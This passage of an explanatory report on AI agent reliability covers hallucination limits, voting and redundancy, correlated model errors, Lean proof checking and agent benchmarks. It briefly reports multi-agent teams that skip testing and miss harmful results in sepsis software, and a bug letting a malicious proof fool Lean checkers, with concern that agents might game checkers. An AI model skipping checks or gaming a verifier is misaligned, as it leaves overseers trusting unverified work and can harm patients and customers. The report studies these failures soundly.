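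This leads to a rough estimate of the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Facts that appear once matter because their share indicates how many facts the text leaves out.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. They want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few tests for false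 statements would not outweigh the incentive to guess.

Developers can change how models are scored, so the argument about scoring gives little support to the claim that errors are inevitable. The mathematical limit applies to models after pretraining, before developers try to correct them. It also matters less for an agent that can look up a booking than for a chatbot that has to remember a birthday. If the agent misapplies a clear refund rule, the cause is a weakness in the model that better training may reduce.

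### Claims that some false output is unavoidable

Other papers make stronger claims. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as a mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, as given by a function. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination.

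Neither Rice's theorem nor a proof about all inputs implies a failure rate on the inputs people actually use. A model could be wrong on infinitely many unusual questions and still process every refund correctly.

A model can also avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Xu and colleagues define hallucination so that this reply counts as one whenever the true answer is something else. Their result therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must state falsehoods.

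### The price of declining

A model that always declines is useless, so it matters how many good answers are lost in avoiding the bad ones. Suppose the refund agent would get 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong, and the airline lets it pass the 100 where its confidence is lowest to a clerk. If these include 40 of the 50 mistakes, the agent makes ten mistakes in the 900 refunds it keeps, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%. But the clerk has to process 100 refunds, 60 of which the agent would have got right. The clerk will also make some mistakes, perhaps more than usual if these are the hardest cases.

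If the agent's confidence has no relation to its accuracy, declining to handle 100 refunds removes only about five mistakes, and the error rate on the rest stays at 5%. Declining therefore helps only if the agent can tell, at least to some degree, when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence on this is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research showing that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Neither finding shows how well an agent can judge its chance of being right on a long task with many steps.

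Kalai and colleagues review theoretical work suggesting that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

Pan and colleagues would count an agent as reliable when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and declines or asks a person for help. This definition is reasonable, but an agent that passes every refund to a clerk would get a perfect score. A buyer needs to know how often the agent declines or asks for help, and how often it is wrong when it does neither.

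The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent takes actions as well as answering questions. If it cancels a passenger's old flight and then declines to book the new one, the passenger may be worse off than if it had declined at the start.

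## What redundancy and checking can achieve, and what the hardware floor proves

Engineers have known since the 1950s that a machine can be much more reliable than its parts, so imperfect parts alone don't excuse its failures. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1956) studied circuits whose components each give a wrong output with some fixed probability. His solution was redundancy, which means doing or storing something more than once so that the system can outvote or correct a single failure. With enough redundancy, designers can drive the probability of error towards zero, according to the summary by Leverentz and Thomas (2018) in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*.

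### Majority voting

Suppose three units do the same calculation, each is wrong with probability *p*, and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. It fails if exactly two units are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so voting reduces failures from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. If *p* is above 0.5, voting makes the system worse, because the majority is usually wrong.

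The formula leaves out the voter, which can also fail. If the voter errs once in 100 times, the system is still wrong about 1% of the time. Von Neumann carried each value on a bundle of wires, with many voters working on the bundle at once, so that the system didn't rely on any single voter. Gács (1986) adds that even stored information decays in such a machine unless the machine actively maintains it.

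The formula also assumes that the units fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate parts fail together for one reason, such as a shared power supply. Suppose a tenth of each unit's failures are of this kind and affect every unit at once. All three then fail together with probability 0.001, and each fails separately with probability 0.009. The system's failure rate is about:

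0.001 + 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

This is four times the rate with independent failures, and adding more copies barely reduces it:

| Copies | Failure rate if all failures are independent | Failure rate if a tenth are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

Voting among redundant copies cannot correct a failure that all of them share, however many there are. Once a system has three copies, any further money should therefore go toward removing the shared cause.

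### Programs that fail together

Voting works well for worn-out hardware, because one chip's wear has little to do with another's. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this does not automatically hold for software. Three copies of one program contain the same faults, so they fail on the same inputs.

The obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job and the result is decided by a vote among the programs' outputs. The method dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It helps only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

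Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million tests on each of 27 versions. Versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and many failed in exactly the same way on the same input, as the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence did not hold, at least for the problem they had chosen. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson complained that critics had misdescribed it.

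Programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 990 of 1,000 refund requests are easy, and every program decides them correctly. The other ten are so hard that each program independently gets them wrong half the time. Each program then errs on 0.5% of requests. If errors were spread evenly over all requests, two programs would both be wrong on 0.0025% of them (0.005²). Instead, they are both wrong on a quarter of the hard ones, or 0.25% of all requests, which is 100 times as many. A vote among three programs doesn't help here, because the majority is wrong on half the hard requests, just as a single program is.

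Using different programs can still be worthwhile, because three programs that share some of their failures are usually better than one. But it is hard to justify claiming a specific benefit. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot confirm that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability aircraft need, and they find the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

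Cost used to be the other obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code reports that people are experimenting with them again. Whether the versions fail separately now depends on whether the models that write them make different mistakes.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

The models tested so far often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

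Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random guessing is a low bar for comparison, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong answers, and human candidates fall for the same ones. The percentages also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often a second model would catch the first one's mistake. But since two models that are both wrong often choose the same answer, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

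This matters for companies that use one model to grade another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company.

Forecasts provide a second measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. If errors have a correlation *r* and are equally large on average, averaging *n* forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by:

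(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

With three human forecasters and *r* = 0.2, the variance falls by 53%. With the three models it falls by only 15%, which reduces the typical error by about 8%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* therefore describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise".

This probably exaggerates how similarly the models reason. If an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently. The human figures come from a different study, whose questions may have had less surprising outcomes. All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Still, a company that buys models from three suppliers should not assume that their errors are independent.

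### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model even at the time, and made every move correctly.

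Each call to the model covered a single move. The system asked for the same move several times, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability:

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of *k* = 3. When the model answered briefly, it was wrong about once in 1,000 times. At that rate, voting with a lead of three picks the wrong move only about once in a billion times, so the whole puzzle succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the model would practically never finish. If the model were wrong once in 100 times, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance of success, but a lead of four would raise it to 99%. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task, so voting stays practical even for extremely long tasks.

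Several conditions made this possible:

- Meyerson and colleagues included a correct strategy for the whole puzzle in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Each step was tiny and had exactly one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for exact matches.
- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one at every step.
- Repeated attempts at a step mostly failed independently. In two runs on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times.

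The last condition did not hold perfectly. A few steps were much harder for the model than others, for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning. The system discarded both kinds instead of repairing them. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

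Meyerson and colleagues admit that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, and they leave open how many important tasks people can split up in this way. Voting also reinforces systematic mistakes, even though it removes random ones. If a model handling refunds tends to misread one clause of the policy and gets such cases right only 40% of the time, a vote with a lead of three lowers that to 23%.

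### Agents that check less in a team

In the puzzle, a program counted the votes and every agent had one narrow job. Companies also put agents into looser teams, in which a manager agent divides the work and others carry it out. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams often did less checking than a single agent working alone, even though more agents could mean more chances for one of them to notice a mistake.

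In their clearest experiment, agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 points for the remaining two.

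Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run. In teams of nine agents, the chance that any agent had tested the finished system on real data was lower than when one agent worked alone. Teams also discovered harmful results less often and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Agents tended to stay within their own part of the job. Averaged over the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

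Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined this with a safety document from the manager.

Because the two goals conflicted, a team that caught fewer cases also spent less. The gap may partly reflect a different weighting of the goals, so its size is not an error rate. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were 3 to 17 points, and the lack of checking explained them less well. All five models also came from one company. The experiments are good evidence that adding agents can reduce checking, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary office work.

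### An unreliable producer with a reliable checker

A different approach is to let the producer make mistakes and rely on a checker to reject them. Suppose only one in 100 of an AI's attempted proofs is correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof and one in a million wrong ones. Only about one in 10,000 accepted proofs is then wrong. If the checker instead accepts one in ten wrong proofs, 91% of the accepted proofs are wrong. With a good enough checker, a low success rate takes more time and computing power but adds few errors to the final result.

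The most impressive example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. It was found with the company's AI, Claude, and is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking.

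The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled it, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several checkers had accepted every step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A shorter version of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, also passed.

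People could therefore trust the proof before they understood it. Rubinstein's readable account, a 265-page draft, still left some of the main steps to the Lean version. The number of failed attempts Claude had produced along the way also made no difference to whether the proof could be trusted.

Lean guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, not that it is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that is true but not the intended one. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did,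 but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have been misled. This danger was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted its statement as part of Lean's standard library.

The checker is also software, and in July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. A second, separately written checker did not have this bug, but the researcher who found the bug showed that one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in the second checker. Separate checkers protect well against accidents, but less well against a producer that looks for an invalid proof that both will accept. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that some people worried AI agents might do this to avoid the harder work of finding a valid proof, but he had not seen an agent try it unless explicitly asked to.

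Lean's developers responded by removing shared causes of failure. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one new checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the usual set theory is consistent. The tools that turn this checker into a running program might still contain bugs, so the developers also translated it into another programming language. The same bug in those tools is unlikely to affect both versions. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

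### Which agent tasks have such a checker

A checker of this kind needs an exact definition of success and a way to test for it that does not depend on the agent. Few office tasks have both, but many have parts that do:

| Task | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Staff timetable | Whether it breaks any listed rule | Whether the list is complete |
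| Computer program | Whether it passes a set of tests | What it does with other inputs |
| Airline refund | Whether the booking exists and the sum is within the ticket price | Whether the customer is entitled to the money |
| Summary of a report | Whether each quotation appears in the report | Whether the summary is fair |

In the lower rows, more of the important questions depend on judgement. A company can give those questions to a person or another model, but people miss errors, and a model may make the same mistake as the agent. These checks can still be useful if the company measures how many errors they catch.

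The check also has to come before the action. The proofs that Lean rejected harmed nobody, but an agent gains much less from a checker if it sends the money before checking the booking. When an action is hard to undo, such as a payment, the agent should prepare it and let the checker release it.

### How much failure the hardware can explain

The hardware floor is the failure rate that would remain, because of faulty chips, even if the model never made a mistake. A deliberately generous estimate gives an upper limit. Suppose one device in 1,000 is defective, as Meta's figure suggests, and the model runs on eight devices. Suppose too that every task that touches a defective device fails. The share of tasks affected is:

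1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

The true share should be far smaller, because a defective chip may do nearly everything correctly and many errors inside a model don't affect its answer. If a defective device spoiled one task in 100, the floor would be 0.008%.

Agents fail at many kinds of work several percent of the time or much more often. If an agent fails on 5% of its tasks, at least 84% of the failures have other causes, even under the generous limit, such as misread instructions, wrong assumptions and skipped steps. If it fails on 20%, at least 96% do. Cosmic rays explain even fewer failures, since they cause fewer faults in data centres than defective chips do.

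The limit becomes looser as a task uses more chips. It is 6% with 64 chips and 63% with 1,000, which is too loose to be useful. A large team of agents working for days could well use 1,000 chips, and for such tasks it is better to estimate how often chips actually spoil results. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had one interruption traced to silent data corruption per 3.5 million chip-hours. At that rate, such a fault would affect about one in 440,000 one-hour tasks on eight chips, and about one in 3,500 on 1,000 chips. The real rates could be much higher, because Meta counted only the faults it noticed and using a model is different from training one. But even if Meta had missed 1,000 faults for each one it found, only about one in 440 of the eight-chip tasks would be affected.

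Engineers can also lower the floor, for example by testing chips more often or repeating important calculations on another machine. These measures cost money, so a company may reasonably stop well before reaching the lowest possible rate.

Imperfect hardware therefore makes it unreasonable to demand zero failures, but it doesn't show whether any particular failure rate is low enough. Hardware faults would be a good reason to stop improving a model only if the model's own failures had become rarer than its chips' faults.

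## How often AI agents fail

AI agents fail far more often than the computers they run on. On a set of everyday tasks in late 2026, even the model with the best average failed more than a third of its attempts. Two agents with the same average may fail in very different ways, so an average can't show how reliable an agent is.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an airline has two refund agents that each get 90% of refunds right. One is erratic and has a 10% chance of getting each refund wrong, whatever the type of booking. The other is predictable. It gets every refund right for individual bookings and every refund wrong for group bookings, which make up a tenth of the total.

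Researchers can tell such agents apart by giving them the same task several times. They use two measures:

- pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of *k* attempts at the same task.
- pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all *k* attempts.

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

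Researchers then average the results over all tasks. For the erratic agent, *p* is 0.9 on every task, so pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For the predictable agent, *p* is 1 on nine tenths of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so the average is 90% for any number of attempts.

| Agent | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| Predictable | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The predictable agent is easier to deploy if the airline can recognise the pattern in its failures. A few tests with group bookings would reveal the problem, and the airline could send those bookings to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. The erratic agent could get any refund wrong, so the airline would have to check every one or accept that one in ten is wrong. But if the predictable agent's failures had nothing visible in common, the airline would not know which requests to send to a clerk,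 and the same customers would get the wrong answer every time they asked.

The erratic agent is better when a reliable checker can reject wrong results, as Lean does with proofs. The agent can then try again, so pass@k is the relevant measure. When results are hard to check, pass^k matters more.

### Measuring more than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics. The table gives one formula for each dimension.

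| Dimension | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Coping with rephrased instructions | Accuracy with rephrased instructions ÷ accuracy with the original ones, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
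| Safety | Risk from broken rules | 1 − (probability of a violation × its average severity) |

Outcome consistency is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic refund agent would score (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and the predictable one 1. (Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, which makes scores come out slightly high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2.)

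An early version of the study had a mistake in this metric. Any task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail scored zero, so four successes in five runs counted as 0 instead of 0.36. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction and credits four readers with spotting the error.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 of the 466 tasks in GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and changes to airline bookings. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They repeated each task, and also rephrased the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools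 fail with a probability of 20%.

Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. Most coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

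Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models on the dashboard, was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Both are now several releases old, so the trend may have changed.

### How much reliability has improved

The contrast between accuracy and reliability is partly a result of how the scores work. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate gets 80.0% right and scores 0.85. An agent that fails nearly every task is highly consistent, so its score is already good before it improves. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with only 0.55 for one that gets about half its tasks right. An agent can therefore get better at every task while becoming less consistent.

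The overall score also averages dimensions that vary by very different amounts between agents. Robustness is 0.92 for the least accurate agent and 0.97 for the most accurate, so it had little room to improve. Predictability differs much more, from 0.43 to 0.81. Some of that difference comes from accuracy itself, since an agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

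The study establishes that accurate agents still give different results on repeated runs, and that a buyer can't infer this from their accuracy. The dashboard doesn't show that agents stayed about as dependable over two years of progress, because the consistency metric gives the same score to an agent that consistently succeeds and one that consistently fails, though the first is far more useful.

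Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, which would make separate reliability metrics unnecessary. They accept this only for a model with perfect accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives the objection some support. It applies the same metrics to CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research and the best ones score close to the maximum. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

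The other objection is that taking different steps to reach a right answer is not a defect. Two of the consistency metrics compare an agent's actions across runs, and agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. A coding agent might change a web form before the server on one run and do the reverse on the next, with equally good results. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this variation makes work harder to review and undo, but they agree that an agent with several ways to do a task may cope better with obstacles, and they let users leave these metrics out. Leaving them out seems right for most office work. When the order does matter, such as when a refund agent has to verify a caller's identity before discussing the booking, a test of that one rule is more useful than a general similarity score.

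### Whether agents know when they are wrong

An unreliable agent would be much easier to use if its confidence showed which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the agent was more confident about every success than about any failure. The 15 agents on the dashboard score between 0.54 and 0.75.

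These scores are too low for the triage an airline would want. In the earlier example, an agent sent a clerk the 10% of refunds it was least confident about, and these included 40 of its 50 mistakes. Catching that many would require a score of about 0.87.

Discrimination has also improved less than calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong and need checking. On GAIA, some of the most recent models discriminated worse than older ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that no agent seemed to discriminate better than guessing on CORE-Bench, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination.

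### Everyday tasks in late 2026

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figures on repeated attempts. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task comes with almost 200 files, some outdated or contradictory, and a short request, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement, including safety requirements such as keeping private information out of an email.

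Researchers tested 19 models in November and early December 2026, nearly all of them in five harnesses. A harness is the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. With three effort settings and three attempts at each, this came to 84,600 attempts.

| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best average | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
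| What GPT-6 Astra would score if every task were equally hard | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-6 Astra falls between the erratic refund agent and the predictable one. It passed all three attempts in about half of cases and failed all three in about a quarter. In the remaining quarter, it passed some attempts and failed others, so a user would have needed some luck to get a usable result.

Pass rates also depend on the model's effort setting and the harness it runs in. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest effort setting and 66.4% at its highest, the best result of any model at that setting. Switching harness typically changed a model's score by about 8 points, much less than switching models did. Among the five best models, however, the choice of harness mattered slightly more than the choice of model.

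### What counts as a failure

The restaurant task shows how strict the grading was. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, or 98%, but passed in only 220, or 26%. In 518 attempts, the agent's only mistake was not naming all the files that supported its choice. The request did ask for these sources, which would matter to someone who had to justify an expense but not to someone who just wanted a place to eat. Similar requirements appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so the pass rates understate how often agents got the main point right.

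The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks, one requirement at a time, and it made mistakes too. When people regraded a sample, they confirmed 186 of the 198 passes but only 64 of the 80 fails. Since one wrong fail is enough to fail a whole attempt, the true pass rates may be higher than the measured ones, though wrong passes raise the measured rates. Random grading mistakes also make agents look less consistent than they are.

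GPT-6.1 Sol was also tested and came third, with 61.4%. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges particularly overrate models from their own company. This is a reason to give little weight to the order of the top three models, which were only 1.1 points apart.

Agents failed at least one safety requirement in 17.1% of attempts. When they met every other requirement, they still failed a safety requirement 11.2% of the time. A company that checks only whether the work is correct would miss these cases. But Koc and colleagues didn't measure how much harm such failures would do, and people confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in the regraded sample.

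### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests whether models are reliable on questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets full credit for a family only if it answers correctly and consistently across variants and repeated attempts.

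The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Their rate of consistent success averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some weaker models did far worse, including one that was right at least once in nearly every family of questions but consistently right in only 18.6% of families.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which at least one of five models had made a mistake in four attempts, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random selection of easy questions. Pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. A refund agent that reads only text might therefore do considerably better. But an agent has to get many steps right in a row, while each of these questions needs only a single answer.

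### Work that takes people hours

Agents do worse on longer professional tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

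The rates also depend on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are a company's estimates about its own product, and both the success rates and the task lengths are uncertain. The success rates count only work that agents finished unaided, so the 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks not counted as successes probably include some that an agent completed with a little help.

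The research group Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed every task when an Epoch researcher first tried this in February. In Epoch's October round, the two best models scored 65% on average.

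In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

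An agent can average 82% without producing any acceptable work, because a report can be mostly good and still need an expert to fix it. Whether this counts as failure depends on how long it takes to fix the report. If an editor can correct a draft in ten minutes, an agent that never meets the standard may still save most of a day.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent tested, Claude Fable 5, produced work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out. The projects were in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. More capable models have appeared since the report, so the current figure is probably higher.

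### Time horizons

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so some researchers summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, not the time the agent takes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon measure in 2025. It timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to agents and fitted a curve to the success rates. The best model at the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning that it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people about an hour. This horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long. Agents can now do much longer tasks, but the gap between the two horizons still matters because few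 companies would accept work that is wrong half the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that converts one horizon into another. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with a fixed half-life. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

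success = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Solving for *t* gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability *q*:

*t* = *H* × log₂(1/*q*)

For *q* = 0.99, log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all three-hour tasks would have these horizons:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 hours |
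| 80% | 0.32 | 58 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 2.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 16 seconds |

Raising the 99% horizon from 2.6 minutes to three hours would take about six doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, agents would take about three and a half years to go from completing half of three-hour tasks to completing 99% of them.

### Does the constant-hazard model hold?

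The model is plausible because errors compound over the steps of a long task. Ord found that it fitted METR's data reasonably well.

But the fit is imperfect. The model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while METR's estimate was about a fifth. OpenAI's figures don't fit the model either. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. A rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours would imply about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but the reported rate is 35%. For March, the model predicts 5% on the longer tasks, but the reported rate was 13%.

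One reason may be that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of the easier half of tasks and 25% of the harder half, for an average of 52%. If every task became twice as long, the rates would fall to 62% and 6%, for an average of 34%. Squaring the 52% average would give only 27%. A mixture of tasks can therefore appear not to fit the model even if each kind of task does. OpenAI's researchers may also give agents long tasks only when they expect them to go well, and agents may fix some of their mistakes along the way.

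These details greatly affect estimates at high reliability. METR's kind of curve allows success to fall more gradually with task length than Ord's does. If its 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon, the three-hour agent's 99% horizon is about 52 seconds, compared with 2.6 minutes on Ord's curve. The two curves can look similar where researchers have plenty of data and still differ threefold at 99%, where they have little. A company that needs 99% reliability should therefore test its agent on tasks of the length it plans to assign instead of converting from the 50% horizon.

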